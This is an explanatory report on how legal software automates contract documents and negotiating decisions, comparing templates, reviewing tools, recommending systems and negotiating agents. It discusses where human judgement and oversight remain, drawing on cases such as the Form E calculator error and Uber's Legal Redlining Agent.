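# Automating documents and automating decisions in legal software: where human judgement stays

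## What is the difference between automating a document and automating a decision?

Document automation software applies choices that a person has already made. It assembles a document from a template, a set of rules and a user's answers. For example, a manager answers a list of questions, and the program produces an employment contract to match. Other software recommends or makes choices. A recommending system proposes a legal or negotiating choice, such as accepting the other side's change to a clause, and a person adopts or rejects it. A negotiating agent makes such choices and communicates them itself, within limits that someone set in advance.

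Contracts show the difference well because two sides have to agree on the terms, whereas a will or a deed comes from one side. Most issues in a contract can be handled in several ways, and each side proposes its own. Marc Lauritsen, a lawyer and software developer, called contracts "congealed choices" in *Enhancing Contract Playbooks with Interactive Intelligence*, an article in The Journal of Robotics, Artificial Intelligence & Law (2018). Software that changes a contract's wording may therefore be making a choice, and it isn't always obvious when.

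### From first draft to signature

A negotiated contract often starts from one side's standard form. The other side, the counterparty, replies with redlines, which are marked changes to the draft that the first side can accept, reject or alter. The two sides exchange drafts until neither wants more changes, and then someone with authority signs for each. *LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents* (2025) notes that contracts frequently depart from their templates to fit particular circumstances or negotiated changes.

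Sales or purchasing staff on each side usually settle the price and the main commercial terms. In-house or outside lawyers turn those terms into clauses and argue about who bears which risk. A manager may have to approve an unusual concession.

The BBC's *Can AI cut humans out of contract negotiations?* describes a short negotiation over a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), which sets the terms on which one organisation shares confidential information with another. It was a product demonstration with software acting for both sides, but the changes were ordinary. The first side received the draft by email, cut its term from six years to three and changed the governing law from Russia to England and Wales. It also replaced unlimited liability with a £1m cap and deleted wording that would have freed the other party from liability in certain situations. The other side added a clause that made the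 £1m agreed compensation for a breach instead of a maximum. The first side deleted that clause and accepted liability for direct losses only. Both sides accepted the fourth version, which went to an online signing service.

All of that took a few minutes, but people take longer. At Prosapient, the company on the other side of the demonstration, three people work on contracts and have 20 to 30 client negotiations open at any time. Some take 48 hours and others 12 months.

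A company that signs many contracts often writes down its negotiating positions, clause by clause, in a playbook. The preferred position is the term the company wants, the fallback position is the term it will settle for, and the walk-away position is the point beyond which it will not agree. The playbook also lists the exceptions that need someone's approval. Software that applies the playbook should pass any case outside the set limits to a person, a step known as escalation.

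### A liability cap and a data-breach promise

For example, a supplier provides an online service for an annual fee. Its contract includes a liability cap, which is the most the supplier would have to pay if it broke the contract. The supplier prefers a cap of 100% of annual fees and will accept up to 150%. Anything higher goes to a lawyer, who decides where to stop, so the playbook contains no walk-away position. The customer returns the draft with the cap raised to 140% and, in another clause, a new promise that the supplier will pay for data breaches, with no upper limit.

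If the fees are £1m a year, the first change exposes the supplier to at most another £400,000, which its playbook allows. The second could cost the supplier more than it will ever earn from the contract, and it makes the figure in the cap clause much less important.

A template would produce the supplier's original draft, with the cap at 100%, but would not be used after the customer sent back changes. A reviewing tool would mark the 140% as a departure from the preferred position, and perhaps flag the data-breach promise, but would leave the reader to decide how to reply. A recommending system would propose a reply, probably that the supplier accept 140%, and wait for approval. A negotiating agent would send that reply to the customer without waiting for approval, unless it detected the uncapped promise and escalated the case.

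### Four stages of automation

Research on how people work with machines can help classify these kinds of software. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) divided the work a machine can take over into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. A designer can automate each stage to a different degree, from not at all to completely. Parasuraman and his colleagues wanted an objective basis for deciding which functions to automate and how far, and argued that this choice matters because automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it.

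For the supplier, acquiring information means finding every clause in the returned draft that affects its liability. Analysis means comparing those clauses with the playbook and working out their combined effect. The next step is to choose whether to accept, refuse or make a counter-offer. Finally, a person or software has to write the redline and send it.

| Kind of software | Acquiring information | Analysing it | Selecting a decision | Carrying it out |
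|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template | A user answers questions | Little or none | People choose: the template's author in advance, the user through the answers | Software writes the draft |
| Reviewing tool | Software finds the clauses | Software compares and flags them | A person chooses | A person writes and sends the reply |
| Recommending system | Software finds the clauses | Software compares them with the playbook | Software proposes, a person adopts or rejects | Software writes the redline, a person sends it |
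| Negotiating agent | Software finds the clauses | Software compares them with the limits | Software chooses within the limits | Software writes and sends the reply |

A single product can span more than one row. Document automation mostly belongs to the last stage, but Lauritsen observes that it can also detect when a user has left out something important or included something ill-advised, which is a small piece of analysis. Luminance, a British legal software company, sells a reviewing tool that colours acceptable clauses green, unacceptable ones red and non-standard ones amber. According to the BBC, the tool can also redraft a clause, which is a form of recommendation.

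Recommending systems are now part of ordinary office software. In April 2026 Microsoft (2026) announced a preview of Legal Agent for Word, which compares clauses with a company's playbook and proposes edits as tracked changes. *Streamlining Industrial Contract Management with Retrieval-Augmented LLMs* (2025) describes a research system that works from past negotiations instead. It identifies revised clauses that are likely to be unacceptable, retrieves similar revisions from a database and generates alternatives that are more likely to be agreed, for a legal expert to consider.

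Luminance also makes a negotiating agent, the successor to the one in the BBC's demonstration. Luminance (2026) says the agent reads the contract, rewrites risky clauses, sends drafts to the counterparty and responds to the changes that come back, without requiring human intervention. In March 2026 it was still in beta with selected customers.

One weakness of the four-stage model for this purpose is that its third stage covers both proposing a choice and making it, and separates the two only by degree. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, distinguish them more sharply. Their chain runs from prediction to recommendation to decision to execution, with a separate test for each link. A recommendation must rest on proper grounds. For a decision, they ask whether the person who adopted the recommendation exercised "a judgement or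 a reflex", and whether that person could in fact have overridden it.

### Cases that blur the line

Suppose a salesperson fills in the supplier's template and gets a contract with a cap of 100%. A lawyer, not the salesperson, chose that figure, perhaps two years earlier, for customers in general. This is usually an advantage, since pre-approved wording reduces risk and keeps a company's contracts consistent. But the lawyer knew nothing about this customer, and the salesperson, who does, may not realise that the figure was a choice.

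Some defaults have no clear author. Lauritsen describes software that examines a collection of documents, such as 500 licence agreements, shows how often each term appears and in what variations, and so builds a standard template. People can then improve the template, but wherever they leave it unchanged, the default is whatever was common in the collection.

A summary can also settle the outcome. Suppose a tool reports the 140% cap to the supplier's lawyer, correctly marks it as within limits, and leaves out the data-breach promise. The lawyer approves the draft. Formally, the software only analysed the draft and the lawyer decided, but the lawyer never had the chance to decide about the promise. An ordinary design can produce this kind of error of omission. One product in Lauritsen's survey searched agreements for provisions that the user had specified and put the findings into summary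 charts. With a tool like that, a risk that nobody thought to specify may not appear in the chart.

The software's influence can start even earlier. Thomson Reuters' *CoCounsel Legal — July 2026 Releases* (2026) describes a contract reviewer that identifies the agreement, the party the lawyer represents and the applicable playbook before the lawyer begins. This saves tedious setup, but a wrong playbook would skew every later suggestion, and each suggestion might look reasonable on its own.

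A recommendation that nobody ever turns down may in effect be a decision. Thomson Reuters lets lawyers go through suggested changes issue by issue or "accept in bulk". Microsoft's agent can also apply its suggestions one by one or across the whole document, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Microsoft Launches Its Own Legal Agent For Word*, although Microsoft's description has the user review all edits before approving them. Accepting in bulk is not careless in itself, since a lawyer can read twelve changes closely and then accept them all at once, but it becomes a problem when there are too many to read. Darapaneni and colleagues give the invented example of a lender whose software sends a human reviewer about three hundred proposals a day, which leaves about a minute and a half for each over eight hours. They argue that if the reviewer adopts a recommendation without judgement, whoever answers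 for the recommendation also answers for the decision. They find that recommendation and decision merged in the same way in *SCHUFA*, a European case in which a credit score counted as the decision because the lender adopted it without further assessment.

A negotiating agent can be closer to a template than it looks. If it accepts a liability cap of 140% because the playbook allows 150%, the lawyer who wrote the playbook made that choice, and the agent only compared two numbers. But nobody chose to accept a 140% cap together with an uncapped promise. A sensible human reader would say that the playbook covers this case, since an unlimited amount is higher than 150%. An agent that applied the rule only to the clause headed "limitation of liability" would still close the deal.

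An agent may also work without a written rule. The BBC reports that Luminance's customers build banks of their signed documents, and the software learns from these what terms each company usually agrees to. The company's past habits then take the place of a decision, even if no one there has examined them.

Connagh McCormick, Prosapient's chief in-house lawyer, told the BBC that lawyers on both sides will read the contract before signing, and said, "I'm not committed to anything the AI has done." If he reads all of it, the decision to sign is his own and is based on the full text. But he has less to decide than a negotiator, because he receives a finished deal and can only approve or reopen it. The safeguard also depends on the company keeping that last step. In the same BBC report, Luminance's managing director, Jaeger Glucina, described the human signature as the user's choice.

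The kind of software is therefore a weak guide to how much thought a person gave a contract term. An agent can apply a limit that a lawyer weighed carefully last week, while nobody may have thought for years about the cap in a template. It is more useful to ask who chose the term, when, and what they knew about the case. The head of the legal department might have chosen the 140% cap a year ago, knowing nothing about this customer, and perhaps nobody chose the data-breach promise. This can be hard to find out. Lauritsen complained in 2018 that contracting technology did not make clear which choices people were making, who was making them and why. Luminance now advertises an agent that shows the context and history behind each of its decisions. That would help a company trace a choice, but a record of reasons does not mean that a person considered them.

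### In, on and over the loop

People who write about AI oversight describe a person's position relative to a loop, the cycle in which software takes in a case and produces a result. A human in the loop approves each output before it takes effect. A human on the loop monitors the software while it acts and steps in to handle exceptions. A human over the loop sets the goals and reviews overall results.

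These definitions follow Darapaneni and colleagues, but other bodies use the terms differently. Singapore's data protection authority, the PDPC, treats "on" and "over" as the same in its *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* and adds "out of the loop" for systems that no person can override. In *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the European Commission uses "human-in-command" for the broadest position, which includes the power not to use the system, and says that human intervention in every decision cycle is in many cases "neither possible nor desirable".

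The PDPC suggests deciding how much to involve people by how likely and how severe the harm from a bad decision would be, and two of its examples show the extremes. Grab, a ride-hailing company, makes over 5,000 trip allocations a minute and keeps people out of the loop, since a poor allocation does little harm. Suade Labs, whose software analyses financial regulation, keeps a human in the loop because reading the results takes expert knowledge and a wrong recommendation could be costly. Contract negotiation falls somewhere between the two, depending on the contract.

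In the supplier's case, a lawyer in the loop would approve the reply before it went to the customer. That lawyer could find the data-breach promise in the draft if they had enough time and resisted automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. A lawyer on the loop would watch the agent's negotiations and step in when something looked unusual, but a cap of 140% would not look unusual. A lawyer over the loop would have set the 150% limit and might review the signed contracts every few months, after the supplier had already made the promise. One product can allow more than one of these arrangements. Luminance sells its agent as "Autonomous by default, human in the loop by choice", so customers get the autonomous version unless they choose otherwise.

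## How does template software work, and where are its decisions made?

Many makers of document automation software call it document assembly. The template's author, usually a lawyer or another specialist, makes most of the decisions in the finished document before any user opens the program.

### Building the supplier's liability clause

A template author usually starts with an existing document, such as the supplier's standard contract, and marks whatever changes from one customer to the next. Each marked item becomes a variable, a named gap that the program fills with an answer or a calculated figure. HotDocs, which makes one of the best-known template programs, says an author can turn any word-processor file into a template this way.

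The template's author also has to decide which text should stay the same. In *A Theory Construction Approach to Legal Document Assembly* (1992), the computer scientist Thomas Gordon gives the example of a German divorce petition. He made the spouses' names, addresses and occupations variable but fixed the words "Family Court", because he wanted the template to produce only divorce petitions.

A short template for the supplier's liability clause might look like this, in simplified notation:

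```
ASK  CustomerName   "What is the customer's full legal name?"
ASK  AnnualFee      "What will the customer pay each year, in pounds?"
ASK  PersonalData   "Will we store personal data for this customer?" (yes/no)

SET  Cap = AnnualFee x 100%

The Supplier's total liability to [CustomerName] in any contract
year will not exceed £[Cap].

Nothing in this agreement limits liability for death or personal
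injury caused by negligence.

IF PersonalData = yes
    INSERT "Data protection terms" FROM ClauseLibrary
END IF
```

The ASK lines produce the interview, the series of questions that the user answers on screen. In most products, later questions depend on earlier answers. A user who answers yes to the question about personal data, for example, might then be asked where the supplier will store it.

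The SET line calculates the cap. The sentence about death and injury is fixed text, which goes into every contract because English law does not let a business exclude that liability. The last three lines are a conditional clause, which the program includes only when the answer is yes. Its wording comes from a clause library, a store of approved text that many templates can share. When a lawyer updates the data protection terms in the library, they change in every template that uses them.

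In the final step, the merge, the program selects the passages that apply, fills the gaps and leaves out the instructions. Suppose an invented customer, Northfield Ltd, pays £1m a year and the user answers no to the last question. The program would produce this:

> The Supplier's total liability to Northfield Ltd in any contract year will not exceed £1,000,000.
>
> Nothing in this agreement limits liability for death or personal injury caused by negligence.

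Larger templates also repeat passages and adjust the grammar. The Colorado Bar Association's *What Is Document Assembly* gives an example of a sentence about a client's children that comes out correctly whether the client has none, one or three. Users can also save their answers and reuse them in other documents. This saves typing, but a wrong date of birth will appear in every document that uses it.

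### From Sprowl's processor to interactive playbooks

*Origins of Document Assembly*, by the software company AbacusNext, traces the idea behind template software to the early 1970s, when professors at Brigham Young University's law school noticed how rule-based many legal documents are. A program can follow the same steps as a lawyer preparing a will. The lawyer asks whether the client is married and, if so, for the spouse's name, then asks about children, and needs to ask about a guardian only if any of them are minors.

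In the same decade, the American Bar Foundation, a research institute, began a modest study of whether a computer could assemble wills, trusts and the complaints that start lawsuits. By the time James Sprowl described the project in *Automating the Legal Reasoning Process* (1979), it had a prototype in field tests and its own language for writing templates. Template authors could put its commands directly into the text of a form, which Gordon thought made the templates much easier to understand. Lauritsen and Gordon's *Toward a General Theory of Document Modeling* (2009) credits Sprowl with making it feasible for lawyers to build such applications without a programmer.

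Commercial products kept this basic design. The first version of HotDocs came out in 1993. LexisNexis, which used to own HotDocs, lists law firms, banks, insurance companies and government agencies among the product's users. In 2018 Lauritsen called the industry mature and named ten vendors.

Lauritsen wanted companies to turn their playbooks into templates too. Instead of reading a manual and copying out the right wording, a salesperson would answer questions and receive text that suited the customer. The program could also take account of the salesperson's authority, for example by giving some users only a PDF they could not edit. But he saw that when a company changed its playbook, someone generally had to recode the templates by hand. He also saw that no product was very good at reassembling a draft after people had edited it, which is one reason templates are of little use once negotiation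 starts.

Gordon's more basic objection was that Sprowl's method assumes an author can write a complete and correct procedure for the relevant area of law. Gordon thought this was rarely possible, because legal rules have exceptions and courts discover new ones as they decide cases. Lauritsen and Gordon add that the method mixes the law with the instructions for producing a document, which makes templates hard to check, update or explain. These objections are stronger for a divorce petition than for a liability cap, because the law determines much of what a petition must contain, whereas the supplier can choose its own opening position on the cap and write it down.

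### One judgement, many contracts

Lauritsen and Gordon describe each rule about what a document should contain as "a normative position taken by one or more natural persons" at a particular time. In the supplier's template, a lawyer took the position that the cap should be 100% of annual fees. The lawyer also chose to ask about personal data rather than, for example, whether the customer was a hospital. If the supplier sends out 500 contracts, the program applies those decisions 500 times without anyone reconsidering them.

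This is often a good use of a lawyer's time, because a lawyer can spend three days on a clause that will be used in 500 contracts, when no single contract would justify more than an hour.

A template doesn't clearly show how strongly its author felt about each provision. Lauritsen and Gordon set out a nine-point scale for drafting rules, from "required" through "permitted" to "prohibited", and note that ordinary templates have no clear way to express it. In the supplier's contract, the sentence about death and injury is legally necessary and the 100% cap is only a preference, but they look equally firm on the page. A salesperson who wants to please a customer can't tell which one is negotiable unless the playbook or a note in the interview explains it.

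The user supplies the facts, but some questions that look factual require a legal classification. For example, a service may hold the names and work email addresses of the customer's staff, which are personal data under UK law. A salesperson asked whether the service will hold personal data may think the term means something like medical records and answer no. The program would then leave out the data protection terms, and the contract would still look complete.

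The author can reduce this risk by asking about facts the user knows. A question such as "Will the customer's staff log in with their own names or email addresses?" is easier to answer correctly, and the template can then apply the legal category. This moves some judgement from the user to the author, and courts have had to consider whether software that applies legal categories in this way is practising law.

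Lauritsen and Gordon proposed a system that would label a conditional passage to show that it was included because a particular user said the condition applied. The label would help a reviewer who doubted the passage, but it would help less with the salesperson's mistake, because the missing terms would leave no passage to label.

### The Form E calculator

A template gives the same result whenever a user enters the same answers, so a fault in the template affects every document where the answers trigger it. A language model can word a clause differently each time.

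In December 2015, a family law expert, Nicola Matheson-Durrant, spotted an error in the online version of Form E, the official form on which people in England and Wales disclose their finances during a divorce. The form had been online for 20 months by then. According to Engadget's *Software error overinflates thousands of UK divorce settlements* (2015), its net assets calculator ignored liabilities that people had entered as minus figures. Someone with a £300,000 house and £50,000 of such debts would have appeared to have net assets of £300,000 instead of £250,000.

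The justice minister Shailesh Vara (2016) gave the official account in *Family Justice*, a written statement to Parliament. The ministry learned of the fault on 10 December and put a corrected form online four days later. Finding the cases that already contained the error took much more work. Court staff reviewed 36,527 cases and found a wrong figure for net assets in 3,638 of them, or 10%. Of these, 1,403 were still in progress, so staff could warn the courts. The other 2,235 had closed, so the ministry wrote to the people involved to say they could apply for free to have their orders changed.

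This evidence does not fully support Engadget's headline. Vara counted wrong forms, but nobody showed that thousands of settlements had changed as a result. Form E comes early in a case, and the parties often dispute or replace its figures later. Lawyers may also have caught or avoided some errors. In New Law Journal's *Divorce form E* (2015), Kim Beatson, head of family law at the firm Anthony Gold, said practitioners tended not to use the ministry's version and always checked the sums. If that was generally true, the fault probably mattered most to people without lawyers.

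The same formula had also been online between April 2011 and January 2012. It then disappeared for more than two years. In *HM Courts and Tribunals Service* (2016), Michael Gove told a parliamentary committee that officials later found the fault in an old version of a related form, E1. They searched 459 cases and found three E1 forms with the error.

The courts service later made a similar mistake with its online divorce portal. The law requires a couple to have been married for a year before either applies for divorce, so a couple who married on 1 April 2021 could apply from 2 April 2022. From 6 April 2022 the portal accepted applications on the first anniversary, one day early. The judges McFarlane and Roberts (2024) explain in *The Lord Chancellor v 79 Divorced Couples* that a judge noticed one such case in November 2022. This time the courts service corrected the software and dealt with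 that case, but did not search for others until a legal adviser found a second one in April 2024.

The search identified 96 early applications. In 79 of them the couple already had a final order of divorce, and at least 11 people had remarried. A legal adviser had considered each of the 79 cases before the court granted the divorce. McFarlane and Roberts thought that a proper investigation in 2022 would probably have prevented all or nearly all of those final orders. The Law Gazette reported that they held the divorces were not automatically void, so the couples were divorced despite the programming error.

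### Choosing which documents to test

Template software repeats a fault whenever it is given the same input, on any computer and on any day. This spreads the fault but also makes it easier to find. A tester who entered a single debt in Form E as a minus figure, and did the sum by hand, would have seen the error. However, it is hard to think of that test among all the others.

Each independent yes-or-no option doubles the number of possible documents, so ten options give 1,024 documents and twenty give more than a million. A lawyer who spent ten minutes reading each of the 1,024 would need about 170 hours.

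Two documents, one with every answer yes and one with every answer no, are enough to show each optional passage both present and absent, but they can miss faults that depend on a combination of answers. Suppose one option removes a definition that another option's clause relies on. The all-yes document will reveal the fault if it occurs when both answers are yes, but neither document will reveal it if it occurs only when one answer is yes and the other is no.

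An author can test every combination of every two options with only six documents. In this table the letters A to J stand for the ten options:

| Test document | Options answered yes |
|---|---|
| 1 | None |
| 2 | A, B, C, D, E, F |
| 3 | A, B, C, G, H, I |
| 4 | A, D, E, G, H, J |
| 5 | B, D, F, G, I, J |
| 6 | C, E, F, H, I, J |

Each option is set to yes in exactly three of the last five documents, and no two options have the same three. There are ten ways to choose three documents from five, which is just enough for ten options. Any two groups of three out of five must overlap, so every pair of options is yes together in at least one document. Because the groups differ, each option in a pair is also yes in at least one document where the other is no. The first document covers the case where both are no.

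Reading six documents at the same speed takes an hour. They won't reliably reveal a fault that appears only when three particular answers are given together, so an author should add documents for the combinations of answers that users choose most often and those where a mistake would be most serious. In a real template, options also depend on each other, which rules out some documents and makes others more important.

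Numbers and dates need their own tests, especially at the limits. For the divorce portal, the useful dates to test were the first anniversary and the day after it. For the supplier, the tests might include a fee of zero and a fee with pence. The tester has to work out the right result separately, but will still miss an error if they share the author's misunderstanding. Someone who believed that a couple could apply on their anniversary would have marked the portal's behaviour as correct.

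An author can save the test answers and run them again after every change to the template. Companies revise their templates when the law or their playbook changes, and each revision can introduce a new fault or bring back an old one. If officials had kept a test for the 2011 Form E formula, that test would have failed again in 2014.

### Mistakes in the answers

These tests check the template, but they can't show whether a future user will enter the right facts. Suppose a salesperson has agreed a three-year contract at £1m a year and types the total, £3m, as the annual fee. The supplier's template would print a cap of £3m, twice the highest figure the playbook allows without a lawyer. The customer would have little reason to object. The author could guard against this by also asking for the contract's length and total value, and having the program compare the figures.

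Some wrong answers are harder to detect because they are valid. On 3 October 2023 a staff member at the law firm Vardags meant to apply for a final order of divorce for one client but opened the file of another, Mrs Williams, who was still in a dispute with her husband about money. The firm submitted the application through the online portal, which granted the divorce 21 minutes later. The firm discovered the mistake after two days.

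Sir Andrew McFarlane, the senior family judge in England and Wales, rejected the suggestion that one wrong click had caused this. In *Williams v Williams*, McFarlane (2024) explains that a solicitor using the portal selects a case, passes through several screens that prominently show the couple's names, and then confirms on a last screen that also shows them. The staff member went through all of these screens. The portal's legal checks could not have stopped the application, because Mrs Williams had been entitled to apply for a final order since 21 September, although she had not asked her solicitors to do so.

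A deputy district judge signed an order on 17 October that was meant to set the divorce aside, but its wording left out the part that would have done so. The husband had not received formal notice of the application, and his barrister said that for months he did not know whether he was married. McFarlane cancelled that order and, on 10 April 2024, refused to reverse the divorce. His reasons were that the solicitors had general authority to act for Mrs Williams, the court had followed the correct procedure, and other people need to be able to rely on a final order, for example when one of the couple remarries.

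McFarlane also pointed out that people who handle their own divorce cannot make this mistake, because the portal gives them access only to their own case.

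## How does software recommend or make negotiating decisions?

Once the customer sends the draft back with changes, the supplier has to answer each one. Recommending systems and negotiating agents follow roughly the same steps. The software finds the changes, works out what each one is for, and looks up the supplier's position and past decisions. It then chooses whether to accept, reject or counter each change, and drafts the wording and a reason. Finally, it sends the reply to the customer or passes it to a person.

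Ordinary program code can do some of this work, and gives the same answer every time. The rest depends on a language model, which is a program trained on large amounts of text so that it can interpret and write text. A company can test code much as it tests a template, but it is harder to predict how a model will interpret a clause nobody has seen before.

### From playbook to instructions

Lawyers usually write a playbook for colleagues, who fill in what it leaves out. For example, if a playbook says that a liability cap above 150% of annual fees needs a lawyer's approval, a salesperson will probably realise that unlimited liability needs approval too. Software needs a more explicit instruction to cover the unlimited case.

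Nutrient's *AI contract redlining against a compliance playbook*, a tutorial for software developers, shows how to build each rule from a check, such as whether payment terms are 30 days or less, and a plain-language constraint on any new wording. The supplier's rule might look like this in simplified notation:

```
RULE      Liability cap
LOOK FOR  Wording that sets, raises or removes a limit on what
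          the supplier must pay
READ      CapPercent = the limit as a percentage of annual fees
CHECK     Is CapPercent 150 or less?
IF YES    Accept
IF NO     Send to a lawyer
DRAFTING  Express any limit as a percentage of annual fees.
          Keep the sentence on death and personal injury.
```

Ordinary code can run the lines from CHECK to IF NO. The others need a language model, because customers can express a limit in many ways. For example, a customer with a three-year contract at £1m a year might change the cap to "100% of the fees payable under this agreement". That means £3m, or 300% of annual fees. If the model missed the difference and recorded 100, the code would run correctly but approve a cap at twice the supplier's limit.

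Writing the rules also raises questions that the people who wrote the playbook may never have considered. "Annual fees" could mean the first year's fees or the current year's, and the cap could apply to each claim or to all the claims in a year. Some companies now sell software that does the conversion. LegalOn's *Meet Playbook Agent* describes a tool that turns an uploaded checklist, Word document or spreadsheet into a structured playbook. Ironclad, which makes contract management software, also converts playbooks into explicit rules. This saves tedious work, but the software may guess the answer to an open question, and a lawyer who only skims the new rules may not notice. A mistake here would affect every later contract, as a fault in a template would.

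Even with good rules, lawyers can disagree about the best reply. The legal AI company Harvey rebuilt its playbook software. Its *Rebuilding playbook review as a multi-agent system* calls playbook rules "conceptually simple" but the quality of a contract review "very subjective".

### Two changes to the supplier's draft

In the supplier's contract the cap is in clause 12, where the customer has changed 100% to 140%. The customer has also added clause 19, under the heading "Data protection":

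> The Supplier will pay all losses that the Customer suffers because of a data breach. Clause 12 does not limit this amount.

To find these changes, it is safer for a program to compare the returned draft with the one the supplier sent than to rely on Word's tracked edits. If the customer had switched tracking off before adding clause 19, a program that looked only at tracked edits would find the 140% and nothing else. Comparing the drafts would still miss the promise if the customer had put it in a separate data-processing agreement that the contract refers to, and nobody had given the program that file.

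The next step is to work out what each change is for. The edit to clause 12 plainly raises the maximum the supplier might have to pay. Clause 19 does something similar, but its heading and half its words are about data. A language model might label it "data protection", which is accurate but leaves out the part that matters most to the supplier.

The label affects which rules the program looks up. For clause 12 it retrieves the rule on liability caps, and perhaps some past contracts in which the supplier's lawyers accepted 120% or 150%. For clause 19 it retrieves the rules on data protection, which might cover where the supplier stores data and how soon it must report a breach. Clause 19 doesn't break any of those rules. The rule on liability caps would have sent clause 19 to a lawyer, but the program never applied that rule.

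The program then chooses a reply. It accepts the 140%, since 140 is less than 150. It has found no broken rule in clause 19, so its reply there depends on an instruction that someone at the supplier gave in advance, perhaps without much thought. If the program is set to accept any clause that breaks no rule, it will accept the promise. It can instead be set to send a lawyer any clause that no rule clearly covers, which would include the promise and many harmless clauses.

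A better program would also review the contract as a whole. It could list every clause under which the supplier might have to pay, then check whether the cap applies to each. Clause 19 falls outside the cap, whatever its heading. The model could still overlook a clause when making the list, but it would no longer need to choose the right label first.

If the program does spot the problem, it has to draft a response. It might replace the second sentence of clause 19 with "Clause 12 limits this amount" and add a comment for the customer: "We accept responsibility for data breaches but need an overall limit on our liability." The reply is sensible, but the supplier's playbook doesn't mention data breaches, so the program has made up the supplier's position. A lawyer might have preferred to refuse the promise or to offer a separate, higher cap for data breaches. The polite, confident comment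 makes it easy to forget that nobody at the supplier has chosen between these options.

Code can take over again to make the edit. The Decoder's *Microsoft puts an AI legal agent inside Word for contract review* reports that Microsoft uses a custom algorithm to handle edits consistently. This helps preserve formatting and earlier tracked changes, but it does not affect whether the edit is a good idea.

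Finally, a recommending system shows its proposals to the supplier's lawyer. Harvey's *How to redline a contract with AI* says that the lawyer then no longer has to find the departures from the company's terms, only to "evaluate the deviations and decide what to do about them". This saves work when the list of departures is complete. If the system misses clause 19, the lawyer may never see it, and a negotiating agent that missed it would accept the draft.

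### Uber's Legal Redlining Agent

The ride-hailing company Uber negotiates thousands of contracts a year. Its engineers began building a tool for this work in early 2024, and its legal team piloted it in 2025. Uber's *Scaling AI in Legal*, published in October 2026, describes the tool in unusual detail.

Uber's Legal Redlining Agent runs inside Word. It separates the client's edits from those of Uber's lawyers, tries to infer what the client wants, and compares each change with Uber's policies. For each change, it proposes accepting, rejecting or modifying the wording, drafts a comment to the client with a legal reason, and rates the risk. Uber's lawyers review each suggestion and decide what goes into the reply. In this report's terms, it is a recommending system, although Uber calls it an agent.

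Uber's engineers started with retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a program searches a collection of documents for relevant passages and gives them to a language model along with the question. They used a collection of playbooks and examples from past negotiations. According to FORSMILE's *UberのAI契約レビュー「Legal Redlining Agent」* (2026), a Japanese technology blog's summary of Uber's post, the search failed to find the passages that matched in meaning, the comments had the wrong tone, and the system couldn't handle situations that the playbooks didn't cover.

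The engineers therefore began to record what the lawyers did with each suggestion, including their comments and final wording. The software now has thousands of these records. When a client makes a change, the software searches for similar past changes, narrows them to about 20, and uses a model to discard those in which the client wanted something different.

Newer decisions count for more. The weight of a decision halves every 365 days, a setting that Uber can change:

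> weight = 0.5^(age in days / 365)

A decision from two years ago therefore has a quarter of the weight of one made today, and a decision from six months ago has about 71%. If the software simply added up the weights, three two-year-old decisions to accept a change would total 0.75 and outweigh one decision from six months ago to reject it. A company that has tightened its policy would do better to write a new rule than to wait for the old decisions to lose their weight.

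Past decisions are useful because they cover cases that no playbook author thought of, but they can mislead. A lawyer may have accepted a bad term because the client was unusually valuable, and the record helps later users only if it includes that reason. The software's suggestions also influence the decisions it later treats as examples, so if lawyers accept a poor suggestion in a hurry, the software is more likely to make it again.

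FORSMILE explains that a rules engine, which is ordinary code that applies written rules, handles the policies on which Uber will not negotiate. The engineers didn't want to rely on examples or a model's prediction for these policies. Uber's lawyers attach the rules to sentences in the company's templates that are important or that clients often change. The supplier could use such a rule to protect its sentence on death and personal injury.

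This design suits changes to wording that Uber wrote. It probably helps less with a clause like clause 19, because the customer wrote it and the supplier's template has no matching sentence to attach a rule to. The software would have to rely on similar past decisions and on a model's assessment of the risk. Rules attached to sentences can also be hard to match once the wording changes. Uber's engineers found that exact comparisons stopped working as documents were revised, so they search for similar text instead.

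The engineers also had to keep their own record of the document's wording, because Word gave the program an empty piece of text in place of anything the client had deleted. A deletion can matter as much as an insertion. For example, a customer who deleted clause 12 would leave the supplier with no cap.

When the proposed action is to modify a clause, the software consults past decisions and rules before it drafts a compromise. A model that was simply asked to write one tended to invent terms or use terms that didn't fit the contract's definitions. The drafted comments were sometimes too aggressive and sometimes too conciliatory. Uber's lawyers now write the instructions on tone, in a format the engineers designed.

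Uber reports that average review time has fallen by more than 20% and that the software's decisions are 91% accurate. FORSMILE points out that Uber's post doesn't explain how the company measured accuracy, how many decisions it counted or what it compared them with. The post also doesn't describe the baseline for the time saving.

The 91% could therefore mean several things. It might be the share of suggestions that lawyers accepted unchanged, which would include some they accepted because they were busy. It might come from comparing the software's choices with an expert's on a set of test contracts. It could also be a score from the language model that Uber uses to monitor quality continuously.

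Even on a generous reading, 91% accuracy leaves lawyers plenty to do. If each suggestion had a 91% chance of being right and mistakes were independent, all ten suggestions would be right in only 39% of contracts with ten changes. The 91% figure probably also excludes changes the software missed, since those involved no decision to mark as right or wrong.

Uber built this system before today's more capable software for running agents was widely available, and says it would approach the problem differently now. The system's split between fixed rules and past judgements would still make sense with a better model, because a company that will never accept a certain term gains nothing by using a model to decide on it each time.

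### Products that leave the reply to a lawyer

Most of the large AI companies now sell something similar. In *Microsoft Launches Copilot for Legal* (2026), the legal technology journalist Bob Ambrogi counts four launches in five months: Anthropic's Claude for Legal in May, Google's Gemini Enterprise for Legal in August, OpenAI's Astra for Law in September and Microsoft's Copilot for Legal in October. He finds that all four companies offer much the same thing, legal skills or agents with links to the specialist products lawyers already use. Anthropic's launch, for example, included more than 20 connectors to other software and 12 plugins for areas of legal practice. The companies present these products as tools for a lawyer to work with, so they belong among the systems that recommend decisions rather than make them.

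Microsoft's product, which grew out of the Legal Agent for Word it previewed in April, is now generally available to Copilot customers worldwide. Microsoft reports that during the six-month preview, more than 1,800 people generated nearly 100,000 edits with Legal Agent and kept about seven in ten. People were therefore really using the software and rejecting its suggestions fairly often, which is mildly reassuring. But they averaged only about 55 edits each, or two a week, so many were probably just trying it out. Some of the edits they kept may also be wrong, and the figures exclude any problem for which the software suggested no edit.

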